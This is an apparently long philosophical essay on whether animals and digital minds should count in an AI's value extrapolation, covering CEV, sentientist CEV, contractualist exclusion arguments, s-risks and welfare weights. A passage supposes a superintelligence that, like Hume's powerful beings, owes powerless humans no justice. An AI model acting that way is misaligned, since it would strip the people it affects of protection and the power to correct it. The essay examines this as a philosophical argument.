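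Moret also thinks that mistakes about animals would be harder to notice and stop. Humans who are suffering can usually say so, and try to escape or take control of whatever is hurting them. Wild animals go on breeding and suffering without anyone having to keep them in that condition, and we are often unsure whether a given creature suffers at all. Moret's greatest fear is suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. He doesn't claim to know how likely this is, and he grants that his remedy, giving every sentient being a vote, might do more harm than good. But someone who doubts the remedy can still accept that we would not risk relying on voters' goodwill if the non-voters were human.

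### The "selfish bastards" problem

Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that human voters would treat non-voters terribly. In his example on Arbital, Fred pays for a CEV project, Grace works on it and Evelyn decides not to oppose it. All three fear that 90% of humanity are "selfish bastards" who, under any reasonable extrapolation, would want rights for themselves and the freedom to create artificial people and hurt them. In this scenario, the majority would enjoy being God-Emperors so much that even a strongly opposed minority could not outweigh them, so the earlier hope that a minority can block cruelty fails by assumption.

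Fred and his friends might still feel that fairness requires giving the other 90% a say. Yudkowsky answers, "what about being fair to the artificial people who are being hurt?" One could ask the same about hens, which have no vote either, yet in the case of animals Yudkowsky treated fairness as a matter between voters. Perhaps he thinks fairness to non-voters overrides fairness among voters only when the outcome is bad enough, which is roughly how the check he proposes works.

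The AI first extrapolates everyone's volitions and combines them as if nobody would check the result. It deletes any worry the modelled people have about the check, so that the check can't influence what they choose.

Next, the AI extrapolates only the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and works out whether they would accept everyone's CEV. They can accept or reject the result but can't edit it. The AI also removes any thought of rejecting it in the hope of getting something better later, because the contributors have to judge only whether it is too horrible to allow. If they accept it, the AI acts on it.

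If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, this time discarding every part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would not consult others or care about their welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors then accept or reject this fallback version. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and people reconsider what to do.

Yudkowsky sees a kind of poetic justice in the fallback, since someone who would happily act alone against everybody else can hardly complain if others act alone to remove that part of him. He also argues that fairness doesn't oblige the contributors to run an AI they would regret having built.

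If the check works, it protects the artificial people as long as the contributors' extrapolated volitions find their treatment intolerable. This is safer than relying only on humanity as a whole, since both groups would have to fail before the AI carried out the plan. But the contributors are human and may share the same blind spots. The artificial people still have no influence of their own, and now depend on a smaller group with a veto as well as on the voters.

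The hens are less secure, because the contributors might dislike intensive farming but not think it too horrible to allow. In that case, everyone's CEV would go ahead and the hens would stay on the farms. Shutting the AI down would prevent the creation of artificial people to be used as slaves, but it would leave existing farms running.

If the AI does reach the fallback, the outcome depends on who counts as "others". A man with unchecked power might be generous to every human but care nothing for hens or artificial people. If "others" means other humans, his indifference passes the filter, and the fallback could approve the same slavery as before. If it means every being with a welfare, the filter removes his indifference, but then the designers have decided in advance that hens and artificial people matter, which is the sort of decision Yudkowsky wanted to leave to the extrapolation.

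The check also weakens Yudkowsky's case against giving animals votes. If the contributors can reject a horrible result, they could also reject one produced by a CEV that included animals, so strange animal wishes would be less dangerous. Yudkowsky raises this possibility himself, asking why the AI shouldn't try an animal CEV first and turn to everyone's CEV only if the contributors reject it. He answers that mammals neither sponsor the project nor have any power to stop it.

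## Excluding those who cannot bargain or reciprocate

Under Yudkowsky's answer about mammals, whether a being belongs in the extrapolation base depends partly on what it can do for, or to, the people building the AI. Philosophers have long used similar reasoning to explain why humans owe animals less than they owe each other, or nothing at all. The modern version comes from contractualism, the view that moral or political rules bind people because they could all agree to them. For example, a contractualist would say that neighbours who share a well must not poison it because they could all agree to that rule.

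Garner (2012) notes in *Much Ado About Nothing* that contract theories of justice have dominated debate, so people who defend animals have good reason to seek a place for them in the contract. They already have arguments from rights and from utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. A contract argument might persuade people who accept neither.

### The exclusion argument

David Hume gave the argument a vivid example, though he did not rely on a contract. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that justice exists only because it is useful. People would not need property if everyone had more than they could want, and they stop respecting it after a shipwreck. Hume then imagines creatures living among us who can reason but are too weak to ever resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks we should treat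 them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they would keep their possessions only by our permission. Rules against robbing them would be useless to us because we could rob them without suffering for it. He says this is plainly our situation with animals.

In *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier tries to show that moral restraint can be rational even for people who care only about their own interests. Often everyone does worse when each person pursues those interests directly. Suppose two herders share a pasture. If both overgraze it, they get 1 unit each, and if both hold back, they get 3 each, but each is tempted to overgraze while the other holds back. Both gain by accepting a rule against overgrazing, and Gauthier thinks of morality as the rules rational people would agree on to secure such gains.

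A farmer can't bargain with a hen. She lays eggs whether or not he promises her anything, and she can't punish him for breaking a promise. He may feed her well to get more eggs, but that gives him no reason to treat her well when neglect is cheaper. Gauthier accepts that a morality based on bargaining excludes animals.

In *The Animals Issue*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers grants that most animals have beliefs and desires and can suffer. He excludes them because they are not rational agents, by which he means beings who can live by universal rules such as "Don't tell lies" and weigh up what would happen if most of a community followed a given rule. He thinks rational agents make the moral rules and have no reason to give animals direct rights.

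We can reconstruct a common argument from the three:

1. The rules of justice or morality bind because the parties to them benefit from them or could agree to them.
2. A being is a party only if it has a certain ability. For Hume, it must be able to make others feel its resentment. For Gauthier, it must have something to offer in exchange for their restraint. For Carruthers, it must be able to reason about general rules and follow them.
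3. The parties give rights to other beings only when they have reasons of their own to do so.
4. Hens lack the required ability.
5. The parties have no sufficient reason of their own to give hens rights.
6. So hens have no rights under these rules, however much they can suffer.

The hen's inability to speak or sign does not exclude her. Eggers points out in *A Challenge to Contractarianism* that modern contractarians such as Gauthier treat the agreement as purely hypothetical, so being unable to give express consent can't matter. CEV also relies on hypothetical wishes. If the AI can imagine an infant with an adult's understanding, it could in principle do the same for a hen, and the imagined hen might then pass Carruthers's test. She would still fail Hume's and Gauthier's tests, because imagining that she can reason gives the real hen no power.

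### What the excluded are still owed

Hume's conclusion covers only justice. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would still require us to treat the weak creatures gently. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived the contract tradition, takes a similar position. He asks which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents, wealth or place in society. Animals have no claim to justice under those principles, because they lack a sense of justice. But Rawls says cruelty to animals is wrong, and that their capacity for pleasure and pain gives us duties of compassion towards them, which he does not try to derive from the contract.

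Carruthers is stricter because he treats the contract as the source of all morality. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his 1992 book, he considers whether we might have duties about animals out of respect for the people who love them, just as we might have a duty not to demolish a beautiful building the public enjoys. Such a duty would cover little beyond suffering in public. People who object to factory farms would get the same answer as people who object to their neighbours' sex lives: "If it upsets you, don't think about it."

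Carruthers himself sees that this can't be the whole story. He imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left the solar system for good with a cat and the *Mona Lisa*. Nobody on Earth will ever know what she does to them, so nobody will be upset. Yet throwing darts at the cat out of boredom seems clearly wrong, and throwing them at the painting does not.

His later essay explains the difference by what the act reveals about Astrid. Torturing the cat shows that she is cruel, and cruelty is a vice because cruel people are likely to hurt other people. But he thinks the link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to humans depends on culture. Where people treat animals as purely practical objects, someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the taste of the meat need not be showing cruelty. This explanation would give hens little protection from an AI. If a machine runs the farm and no human handles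 the birds, their suffering may not reveal or worsen anyone's character, though one could still criticise the people who wanted the farm.

Which version of the argument is right matters a good deal for an AI's design. A designer who follows Hume or Rawls could deny hens a vote and still add a welfare term or a rights floor for them out of compassion, but one who follows Carruthers would have no reason to add either for the hens' own sake.

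### Who could protest against the AI

Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital for excluding mammals is about how to prevent a fight over who controls the AI. He does not claim that mammals have no moral importance. He wants the extrapolation base to be a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. He thinks that one vote for each living human stands out in this way and includes everyone in the current political process. Mammals are outside that process and won't get angry at people who try to take over the world without any concern for fairness, so the agreement doesn't need to include them.

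Yudkowsky says much the same about intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, who "aren't here to protest and withdraw political support", and about the dead. He admits that the wishes of dead humans are less likely to be alien than those of any other outsiders. But he would let the living decide whether to extrapolate someone like the physicist Leo Szilard, who "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us." I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote about superintelligence in the 1960s, contributed to the project, but a past contribution is not enough to earn a vote.

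The argument has some force. If a company planned to extrapolate only its own staff's values, billions of people would have a reason to stop it, and its rivals would have a reason to finish first. Hens cannot oppose a company that leaves them out. Some humans would object on their behalf, but Yudkowsky's reply is that those humans should use their own share of influence to do so.

The aim of preventing conflict does not clearly justify equal votes. A commenter on Arbital observes that equal votes would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter argues that the natural way to keep the peace is to give each individual enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. A rich investor who could make the project fail would then get far more influence than a poor farmer who could not. The commenter also lists rival rules, such as equal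 weight for every creature an AI can plausibly extrapolate or for every human who has ever lived, and doubts that any of them is an obvious enough choice to settle the disagreement.

A project strong enough to defeat all opposition would not need to give outsiders any votes. Yudkowsky plainly doesn't want outsiders to be excluded. He also wants the programmers to be fair, or in his words not to be "jerks", and he relies on this when he discusses humans who have no power.

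### Small children and uncontacted tribes

A small child cannot support or oppose an AI project, and an uncontacted tribe has never heard of one. Yudkowsky gives them votes anyway, along with any cryonics patients (people frozen after death) whom future medicine could revive. He argues that ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems much more jerkish than ignoring those of the dead, and that the people he includes will live in the future the AI shapes. He adds that their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them, and that including them keeps the boundary simple.

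The reasons based on fairness and on being present in the future also seem to cover hens, which are alive and powerless and whose lives the AI will affect. Simplicity favours a humans-only rule over one that requires the AI to judge which animals are sentient. But Moret replies that extrapolating a single person would be simpler still, and that nobody thinks this makes it better.

The remaining reason to include people who cannot bargain is that their relatives would fight for them. This distinguishes most small children from most hens, but it doesn't cover an uncontacted tribe, whose members' relatives are mostly in the tribe and have never heard of AI either. So the tribe's members get their votes from fairness or from the simple boundary, and Yudkowsky needs to explain why fairness stops at humans.

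Moret argues that it doesn't. He thinks that if it is unfair to leave out powerless humans, it is equally unfair to leave out powerless animals. He also argues that including every human seems obvious only because societies have come to take more people seriously. If people had decided whom to include many years ago, based on what seemed socially acceptable, they would have left out many powerless humans. Moret thinks they should have looked at the moral reasons instead, and so should we. A defender of CEV can answer that people disagree about exactly those moral reasons in the case of hens, whereas few people today deny that a tribe matters. That is true, but this answer relies on present agreement, which hens could not help shape.

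### Carruthers on infants and social stability

Carruthers develops the argument from relatives much more fully. He needs to, because infants and people with severe dementia are not rational agents on his definition either. Boonin-Vail says in *Contractarianism Gone Wild* that Carruthers has to defend both the claim that contractualism gives full moral standing to all humans and the claim that it withholds that standing from animals without being arbitrary.

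For Carruthers, the purpose of the contract is to find rules that let people live together peacefully, so people must be able to bring themselves to follow the rules without brainwashing. He argues that people by nature love their children and aged relatives as deeply as they care about anything. If the rules protected infants only as their parents' property, the state could use a baby in a painful medical experiment and compensate the parents. Parents would band together and resist violently. Rational agents would foresee this conflict and avoid it by giving every human moral standing.

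He illustrates why protection as property is too weak. If you are trapped in a mine and someone's beloved Mercedes is blocking the only exit, you may destroy the car to get out, even if you could survive the five days until the owner moves it. No parent could accept the same reasoning about a child blocking the exit.

His 1992 chapter adds a slippery-slope argument. No sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or an adult of low intelligence from one with a severe mental disability. If the rules denied rights to some humans, unscrupulous people would soon look for more humans to exclude. The line between humans and other animals is easy to see, so excluding animals carries less of this danger. The argument gives a reason to protect orphans and others whom nobody loves. It would also apply to an uncontacted tribe, but the tribe's members don't need it because the adults are rational agents.

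Critics object that many societies have practised infanticide and remained stable. Carruthers replies that traditional and religious beliefs held those societies together, and that such beliefs can't do this once everyone is free to question them. He adds that most of these societies were close to starvation, so parents may have given up infants they could not keep alive rather than denied that the infants mattered.

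He also denies that pets could gain standing through their owners' love. Attachment to pets may not be universal, it rarely goes as deep as attachment to family, and it would give no standing to species that people find hard to love. Animal-rights activists have sometimes used violence, but he attributes this to their moral beliefs. The parties to the contract can't rely on anyone's moral beliefs, because the contract is supposed to produce morality.

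Parental love is a good predictor of what people would fight over, but it seems the wrong reason to think babies matter. If parents stopped caring, babies would still feel pain. Carruthers can answer that the reason for granting rights doesn't change the rights. He insists that infants have full standing in the moral community. But if so, a being that takes no part in making the rules can still have full rights under them.

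### "By whom" and "for whom"

Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that contract theories merge the question of who makes the principles of justice with the question of whom they are for. In these theories, people of roughly equal power and ability make rules to live by, and justice is owed to those same people. Even if only beings who can reason can draw up principles, those principles can also be for others, as when adults write laws against child labour to protect children. Nussbaum's own approach begins with what each kind of creature needs to live a dignified life, so it does not require the creature to offer anything in return.

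This is an objection to the third premise, that the parties give rights to others only for reasons of their own. Carruthers would say that contractualism needs this premise to explain where morality comes from and why people should care about it. If the parties had to protect hens for the hens' sake, some moral truth would exist before the contract. Nussbaum accepts that consequence, and anyone who thinks that Astrid wrongs her cat, rather than merely showing bad character, will probably accept it too.

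Another way to include animals is to keep the contract and hide more from the people making it. Tom Regan suggested that if people behind the veil don't know their sex or their talents, they shouldn't know their species either. Mark Rowlands (1997) argues for this in *Contractarianism and Animal Rights*. Rawls hides wealth and talent because nobody deserves to be born with them, and Rowlands argues that nobody deserves to be born human or rational either.

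The earlier farm, with its 100 voters and 200 hens, shows how this would work. Under roomy farming, each voter loses 2 units and each hen gains 4. Someone who might turn out to be any of the 300 has a 1 in 3 chance of being a voter and a 2 in 3 chance of being a hen. On average she gains (2 × 4 − 1 × 2) / 3 = 2 units, so she would choose roomy farming. This assumes that a unit means the same for hens and humans, and that she chooses by the average, which Rawls would not do. But she doesn't need to ask how any hen would vote, and a designer could copy her method by counting the hens' welfare directly.

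Carruthers accepts that rational people could set aside the knowledge that they are human, or even rational, just as they can set aside knowledge of their sex, but he argues that they shouldn't. The veil hides features that people widely agree are morally irrelevant, and he guesses that a clear majority thinks species is relevant. A majority view is weak support on its own, since majorities have also thought that sex and race were relevant.

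Carruthers has a better argument from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which people know exactly who they are and look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. A rule that favours men fails because women would reject it, but hens have no such veto over a rule that favours humans. Carruthers also expects that some people would veto a rule giving animals standing because of the burden it would impose. But hens lack a veto only because the theory gives vetoes to rational agents alone. Norcross similarly argues that all the well-known versions of contract theory beg the question against animals.

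In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon considers letting a trustee object to a proposed rule on behalf of a creature that cannot object for itself, which would give animals something like a veto. He does not commit himself to the idea. Under it, a hen's trustee could reject a rule that allowed farmers to keep the hen in constant pain for slightly cheaper eggs.

Carruthers raises three problems for representatives of this kind. They would have no reason to accept anything less than equal rights for animals, including an equal right to life, which he thinks goes much too far. People could demand representatives for plants, mountains and ancient buildings as well. And nobody would appoint a representative for a hen without already believing that her interests deserve protection, so the contract could not be the source of that belief.

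Feinberg's account of interests excludes mountains, because they have no good of their own for a trustee to represent. Giving a hen a trustee doesn't obviously give her equal rights either. The trustee must consider the burden on everyone else and can press only the interests she actually has. She may have as strong an interest in avoiding pain as a human does, but she has no plans for next year that an early death would ruin.

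The charge of circularity is harder to answer. Someone who appoints trustees for hens has already decided that hens count, but a theorist who admits only rational agents has also decided in advance who counts. Baum similarly argues that designers must settle who has standing before an AI can combine anyone's values. Carruthers can justify his choice by saying that only rational agents can make and keep agreements. That explains why only rational agents can have duties, but not why they should owe duties only to one another.

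### When humans are the weaker party

Hume's weak creatures can reason, so they resemble us more than they resemble hens. If a superintelligent AI took the place of the humans in his story and we took the place of the creatures, we could not resist the AI or make it feel our resentment. By Hume's argument, it ought to treat us gently, but it would owe us no justice, and we would keep our homes only with its permission. By Gauthier's argument, it would have no reason to make a deal with us if it could do all our work itself with fewer resources.

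Humans have already treated other humans in this way. Hume writes that the "great superiority" of Europeans over American Indians tempted them to think they stood above the Indians as humans stand above animals, and to abandon justice and even humanity toward them. His wording suggests that the Europeans were wrong. But on his theory their mistake was to overestimate the difference in power, and a people who really could not resist would have had no claim to justice. He also describes nations where men deny women all property, and says that women commonly escape this through charm and persuasion. Women without such influence would apparently have no claim to justice either.

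Carruthers's version does better here. He says that if Mars had rational inhabitants, they would have full moral standing, and his argument doesn't depend on which planet is stronger. Humans would still be rational agents alongside a superintelligence, and an AI able to bargain could also be a rational agent. The superintelligence might prefer a more demanding test, such as the ability to foresee a rule's effects over a thousand years, but Carruthers could reply that humans can already understand and keep rules. That reply would protect humans only if the AI wanted to reach free agreement with everyone who can understand and keep rules, an aim that Scanlon assumes the parties share but that a powerful AI might not have.

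Yudkowsky wants CEV to go on respecting the voters' wishes once the AI is running, when they will be no more able to protest or withdraw their support than other mammals are now. He therefore already wants an AI that protects beings who cannot make it do so. He could say that his point about protest applies only before the AI exists, while people can still stop one another and should use that power to agree on an AI that will respect all their wishes later. This is a sensible plan for humans, but it doesn't justify leaving out hens. For that, he has to rely on his other reasons, such as doubt about whether hens matter or about what they would want after extrapolation.

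## Giving every sentient being a vote

Under Moret's proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV), the AI would aim at whatever all the sentient beings it could affect would agree on after much more thought and in better conditions. Humans would keep their votes, and animals and any digital minds that can feel would get votes too. Beings who don't exist yet would get votes once they came into existence.

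Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and he thinks that almost all animals and possible future digital minds meet that standard. The result could depend heavily on where designers set the threshold. A cut-off of 1 in 10 might exclude mites that a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 would include.

On the farm with 100 voters and 200 hens, SCEV reverses the earlier result. Suppose each hen's extrapolated wishes match her welfare, so that she prefers roomy farming (B) to intensive farming (A) with a strength of 4, and her vote counts as much as a human's. The hens then add 200 × 4 = 800 units for B, against the 100 × 2 = 200 units that the humans would lose. B wins by 600, even without help from the ten voters who care about hens. If a hen's vote counted a quarter as much as a human's, the two sides would tie.

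### How votes could prevent astronomical suffering

Moret's main argument concerns s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering), the outcome he fears most. He describes several ways an AI that neglected non-humans could cause such suffering. Spacecraft might carry microbes to a planet where, over a very long time, animals evolve and suffer. The AI might run simulations of Earth's past that are detailed enough to contain sentient minds. Some of its own subprograms might become sentient, and suffering might influence their behaviour much as pain influences an animal's. Some people might also want to create suffering minds for entertainment.

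Under CEV, only human concern for the victims would count against such projects. Moret accepts that under SCEV humans might still want to start one. But as soon as the victims existed, the AI would extrapolate their wishes, find that they desperately wanted the suffering to end, and almost certainly end it. He concludes that s-risks from the AI's own actions would become almost impossible.

That seems too confident, because the victims get votes only if the AI recognises them. A sentient subprogram might look like any other software, and if the AI judged its chance of sentience negligible, the subprogram would suffer without a vote. The argument also doesn't show that the victims need votes, since a welfare term covering the same beings would count the same suffering without the AI having to work out what each victim would want after long reflection.

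Moret is cautious about trying SCEV in practice, partly because of the risk of a near miss, in which the AI gets almost everything right. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and fail to notice that many were suffering, whereas an AI that valued only humans would have less reason to create them. But Moret also expects that an AI following CEV might create digital minds as tools or in simulations, so it's hard to say which design is riskier. A reversed sign in the AI's objective could also make it pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wants.

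He also worries that if some of the people in charge of the project strongly preferred CEV, pressing them to adopt SCEV might provoke a backlash that left animals worse off than if nobody had tried. He concludes that there are very strong reasons for SCEV, but that other reasons may outweigh them.

### Who should have a say

Moret concedes that most people would probably vote against SCEV, which makes it look undemocratic. He replies that this objection assumes only humans have a claim to representation. He appeals to the all-affected principle, which gives a say to all those affected by a decision, and only to them (Valentini 2024, *Who Should Decide*). *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren 2017) traces the principle's appeal to the thought that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they are at the mercy of forces they can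 hardly control.

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argues that giving a vote to everyone whose interests a decision might affect would mean giving virtually everybody a vote on virtually everything. This seems absurd for a town council, but less so for a superintelligence whose decisions could affect everybody.

A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to those who are subject to the rules. If a country allows a factory to pollute a river that flows across its border, the people downstream are affected but don't have to obey that country's laws. They would get a vote if being affected were enough, but perhaps not under the all-subjected principle.

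Whether hens are subject to rules depends on what that means. They have no legal duties and couldn't understand them if they did. But the law lets a farmer cage a hen and fetch her back if she escapes, so people use force on her under those rules. An AI that ran the farm would control her life even more completely. Someone who thinks being coerced entitles people to a say could therefore include hens under either principle. Valentini argues that neither principle can answer every question about who should decide.

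Even if hens have a claim, it may not be a claim to a vote. Warren argues for having a say partly because it lets people govern themselves together and develop as they do so. A hen in SCEV would do neither, since the AI would consult a model of her without her ever knowing. The same is largely true of humans in CEV, who don't cast ballots either. In both cases, the democratic argument supports taking individuals' interests seriously more clearly than it supports doing so by consulting a model of them.

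A voting system must also settle how much say each being should have. Torbjörn Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* distinguishes giving everyone affected an equal chance to take part from giving each of them influence in proportion to their stake. If we counted heads on the farm, the 200 hens would outvote the 100 humans on every issue, including those that hardly mattered to a hen. A weighted sum makes influence proportional to stake. If each human wanted a new road with a strength of 2 and each hen opposed it with a strength of 0.1, the humans would win by 200 to 20.

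### Whether the extrapolated squirrel is still the squirrel

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has objected that CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version designed by the AI. Moret considers the same objection to SCEV and replies that the AI enhances only its models of sentient beings. The preferences it extrapolates from those models might favor enhancing the real animals too, but he thinks an animal could survive this as the same individual if the changes were gradual, added abilities without removing old ones, and left its memories and relationships largely intact.

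This answers a worry about whether the squirrel survives, but leaves open whether the model in the AI represents the squirrel. A squirrel cares about nuts, nesting places and hawks. Almost everything in a model that can judge a plan for the whole galaxy was added during the extrapolation rather than taken from the squirrel.

When CEV extrapolates a person, it can take some direction from that person's hopes about who to become, such as Fred's hope of hating nobody. A squirrel, as far as anyone knows, has no such hopes, so the designers or the AI would have to decide how much patience, curiosity and sympathy to add. If one reasonable method produced a squirrel that wanted more oak forests and another produced one that wanted to abolish predators, the choice of method would decide the squirrel's vote.

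Moret points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either. The difference is therefore one of degree, though a large one. An adult human already has opinions on punishment, religion and the treatment of animals, which anyone can compare with the extrapolated ones.

Yudkowsky's "spread", a measure of how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, offers a partial solution. Every reasonable method of extrapolation would presumably produce a squirrel that wanted to avoid pain and hunger, so the AI could give those wishes full weight. It could give little or no weight to opinions that changed with the method. This would make the squirrel's vote safer, but the vote would then cover little beyond the squirrel's welfare.

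### Wishes that humans might regret including

The worry extends beyond Yudkowsky's story of animals that vote to become God-Emperors. On Arbital, he suggests that many intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe might have wishes as alien to us as those of an ichneumonid wasp. Many of these wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the larvae then eat from the inside.

Many wild animals want to hunt, and Moret considers whether an AI that extrapolated their wishes might adopt violent goals. He replies that the AI would extrapolate their victims' wishes too. The wish to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest that any sentient being can have, and astronomical suffering would have an astronomical number of victims, so their wishes should easily outweigh the predators'. He admits that nobody can rule out such a disaster, but considers the chance negligible and much smaller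 than the risk from leaving animals out.

Giving every sentient being a vote is a good reply to the story of the God-Emperors, because the animals they ruled would also have votes. The rulers could win only if their enjoyment of ruling outweighed the animals' suffering.

Moret's argument is weaker when the victims are few. In a weighted sum, one gazelle that wants to live with a strength of 1,000 loses to 2,000 animals that each want it dead with a strength of 1. Humans could be outnumbered in the same way. If trillions of animals came to mildly want a world without cities, humans might lose their cities without anyone suffering on an astronomical scale, so the argument wouldn't rule this out.

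Another difficulty comes from CEV's rule that the AI should act only where wishes agree and nobody strongly objects. Lions and zebras disagree about whether lions should eat zebras, and both feel strongly. An AI that followed the rule might therefore leave predation alone. It could more easily prevent people from filling new planets with predators and prey, because CEV requires less agreement to block a plan than to carry one out. The conflict on Earth might also ease if the AI could feed the lions some other way, provided the lions wanted food and not the hunt itself.

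### When insects are the majority

Biologists estimate that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, or roughly 2.5 million for every human. If each ant's wishes counted as much as a human's and were just as strong, human wishes would hardly matter whenever they conflicted with the ants'.

Wild animals number in the trillions even on conservative estimates. If political influence followed numbers, or followed how much decisions affect each being, animals' interests could routinely override housing, transport and even public health measures. Paaske and Martin call this the Numbers Problem in *When Animals Enter the Demos*. Many people would reject that result, but Paaske and Martin think it is hard to explain why animals should count morally but not count politically in proportion to their numbers. They are writing about democracies, but similar reasoning applies to an AI that aggregates values.

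Counting how strongly each being wishes for something reduces the problem somewhat. Ants presumably have no view on who should own a painting, so they would add nothing to either side. But they have a stake in pesticides, farmland and the climate, and their numbers would count fully on those questions.

A designer could also weight each vote by how likely the voter is to be sentient. The philosopher Jeff Sebo has discussed a principle of this kind, which multiplies the chance that a being is sentient by how much its interests would matter if it were. Suppose ants have a 1% chance of being sentient. With 2.5 million ants per human, ants would still have 25,000 times the total weight of humans. If a sentient ant would feel everything with a thousandth of human intensity, the ratio falls to 25. If the intensity is a millionth instead, it falls to one fortieth.

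Weighting votes by intensity of feeling can solve the problem, but nobody knows how to measure how intensely an ant feels, and the answer changes a thousandfold depending on the estimate. A designer who guesses is also deciding whether ants or humans will have more influence over the future.

Paaske and Martin object that weighting interests by cognitive capacity brings back a hierarchy that fits badly with equal moral consideration. This is a serious objection to giving animals more votes for being intelligent, since intelligence doesn't obviously make a burn hurt more. It has less force against the weights just described. If an ant feels less, it has less to lose, so counting equal pains equally would still give it a smaller total. The weights also discount for the chance that the ant feels nothing, as people do with any uncertain harm.

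### Representatives and citizens

Political theorists who want animals represented in politics mostly don't propose extrapolating animals' volitions. Alasdair Cochrane argues instead for officials who represent only animals, in an outline of his book *Sentientist Politics* published in the same symposium as Milburn's *Sentientist politics gone wild* (2020). He thinks legislators who also represent humans would probably neglect animals, because animals have a long history of exclusion, can't take part in making policy and can't hold anyone to account.

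The representatives would train in listening to animals and spend time with the ones they represent. Humans would choose them in regular elections, perhaps through citizens' assemblies. Members of the public would question the candidates, look at evidence of their past performance and discuss who would make the best trustee. Cochrane wants the representatives to identify which of the animals' interests are at stake and weigh them impartially against everybody else's, rather than add up the animals' raw preferences. A list of basic rights for all sentient creatures would set limits on this weighing.

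A proxy of this kind only has to consider how a plan for space travel would affect squirrels, not what an extrapolated squirrel would think of it. A fixed number of representatives would also stop insects from deciding everything. But designers would have to choose that number, and Paaske and Martin warn that such devices can dilute animals' power until their inclusion is largely symbolic.

The farm shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the designers give the 200 hens ten proxies, each counting as one voter who prefers B with a strength of 4. The proxies add 40 units to the 80 from the ten voters who care about hens, giving B a total of 120. The other side has 200, so the hens stay in intensive farming. Their official representatives have done their job honestly but have too few votes to change the outcome.

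A representative for animals will sometimes have to favor some animals over others. Paaske and Martin give the example of wind turbines, which kill and displace animals now but may help many more later by slowing climate change. A single trustee for all of them must weigh some lives against others. Separate trustees for birds and for future animals would at least make the conflict visible, but somebody would still have to resolve it. Cochrane accepts that some members of any community will lose out and asks only that every member receive careful and impartial attention in the decision process, which may do little for an animal that loses its life.

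The elections also have a weakness, because a representative who neglects hens loses office only if human voters notice and care. Cochrane recognises that his system needs a public that feels solidarity with animals. His representatives therefore reduce the hens' dependence on human goodwill without ending it. An AI could help by checking the representatives' claims against evidence about the hens' health and behaviour, but humans would still have to decide whether to dismiss a bad representative.

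Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka want animals to have more than trustees, and they propose citizenship for domesticated animals. According to A-LAW's *Sentient Rights v Animal Rights* (2021), they regard animals as political agents with an interest in liberty for its own sake and a right to take part in politics. Cochrane denies that animals have this interest. He thinks they have strong interests in things such as health, but "no basic right to be liberated." In *Realizing Interspecies Democracy* (Donaldson, Vink and Gagnon, 2026), Donaldson argues for formally involving animals in political institutions, while the legal scholar Janneke Vink prefers changes to the law.

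Animals could take part through their behaviour. A hen who keeps leaving a crowded barn for the yard gives evidence of what she wants, and an AI could count that evidence without imagining what she would want if she could reason like a human. Unlike a trustee's opinion, her behaviour can also surprise the people who look after her. But she can choose only among the options someone gives her, and her movements can't show whether she would accept a painful injection that prevents a disease. A trustee can judge the injection better than she can, so a sensible design might use her choices as evidence and leave matters she can't foresee to the trustee.

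Donaldson and Kymlicka would treat wild animals as sovereign communities with their own territory, largely free from human interference. Squirrels would not become citizens on this view. Cochrane rejects this approach because leaving wild animals alone means letting them suffer and die when we could help. He would protect their habitats by law and include them in mixed communities with humans, but would help them only where the help is likely to work and is in proportion to the harm. Removing predators usually fails this test today, because the prey multiply and crowd out other species, while scavengers lose the carcasses they live on.

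A superintelligence might be able to prevent those side effects. Cochrane would then lose his practical reason for leaving most predators alone, and his representatives would have to decide whether to let the AI remake wild nature. Donaldson and Kymlicka could still tell the AI not to intervene in the wild.

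## Rights floors and weighted welfare terms

A welfare term or a rights floor can protect a hen without anyone having to work out how she would vote. A large enough benefit to others can outweigh a welfare term but not a rights floor.

### Choosing a weight

A designer can calculate a being's weight by multiplying the chance that it is sentient by its welfare range. The welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states the being can experience, relative to the same distance in a human. Suppose the designer thinks hens are 80% likely to be sentient and, if they are, have a welfare range a quarter as wide as a human's. Their weight is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

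On the farm with 100 voters and 200 hens, moving from intensive farming (A) to roomy farming (B) raises total hen welfare by 800 units and lowers the voters' total by 200. At a weight of 0.2, the hens' gain adds 160 to the score, so A wins by 40. They tie at 0.25, and B wins at any higher weight. These sums leave out the ten voters' concern for hens, because adding it to a welfare term might count the same welfare twice.

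The most thorough attempt to estimate such weights is Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, which covers eleven farmed species. Because nobody can directly measure how intensely a chicken feels pain, the group searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 90 traits that might accompany more intense feelings, such as the ability to stop one learned behaviour and switch to another. It then put the results into several models and ran thousands of simulations to see how much the estimates varied.

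| Species | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Median | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

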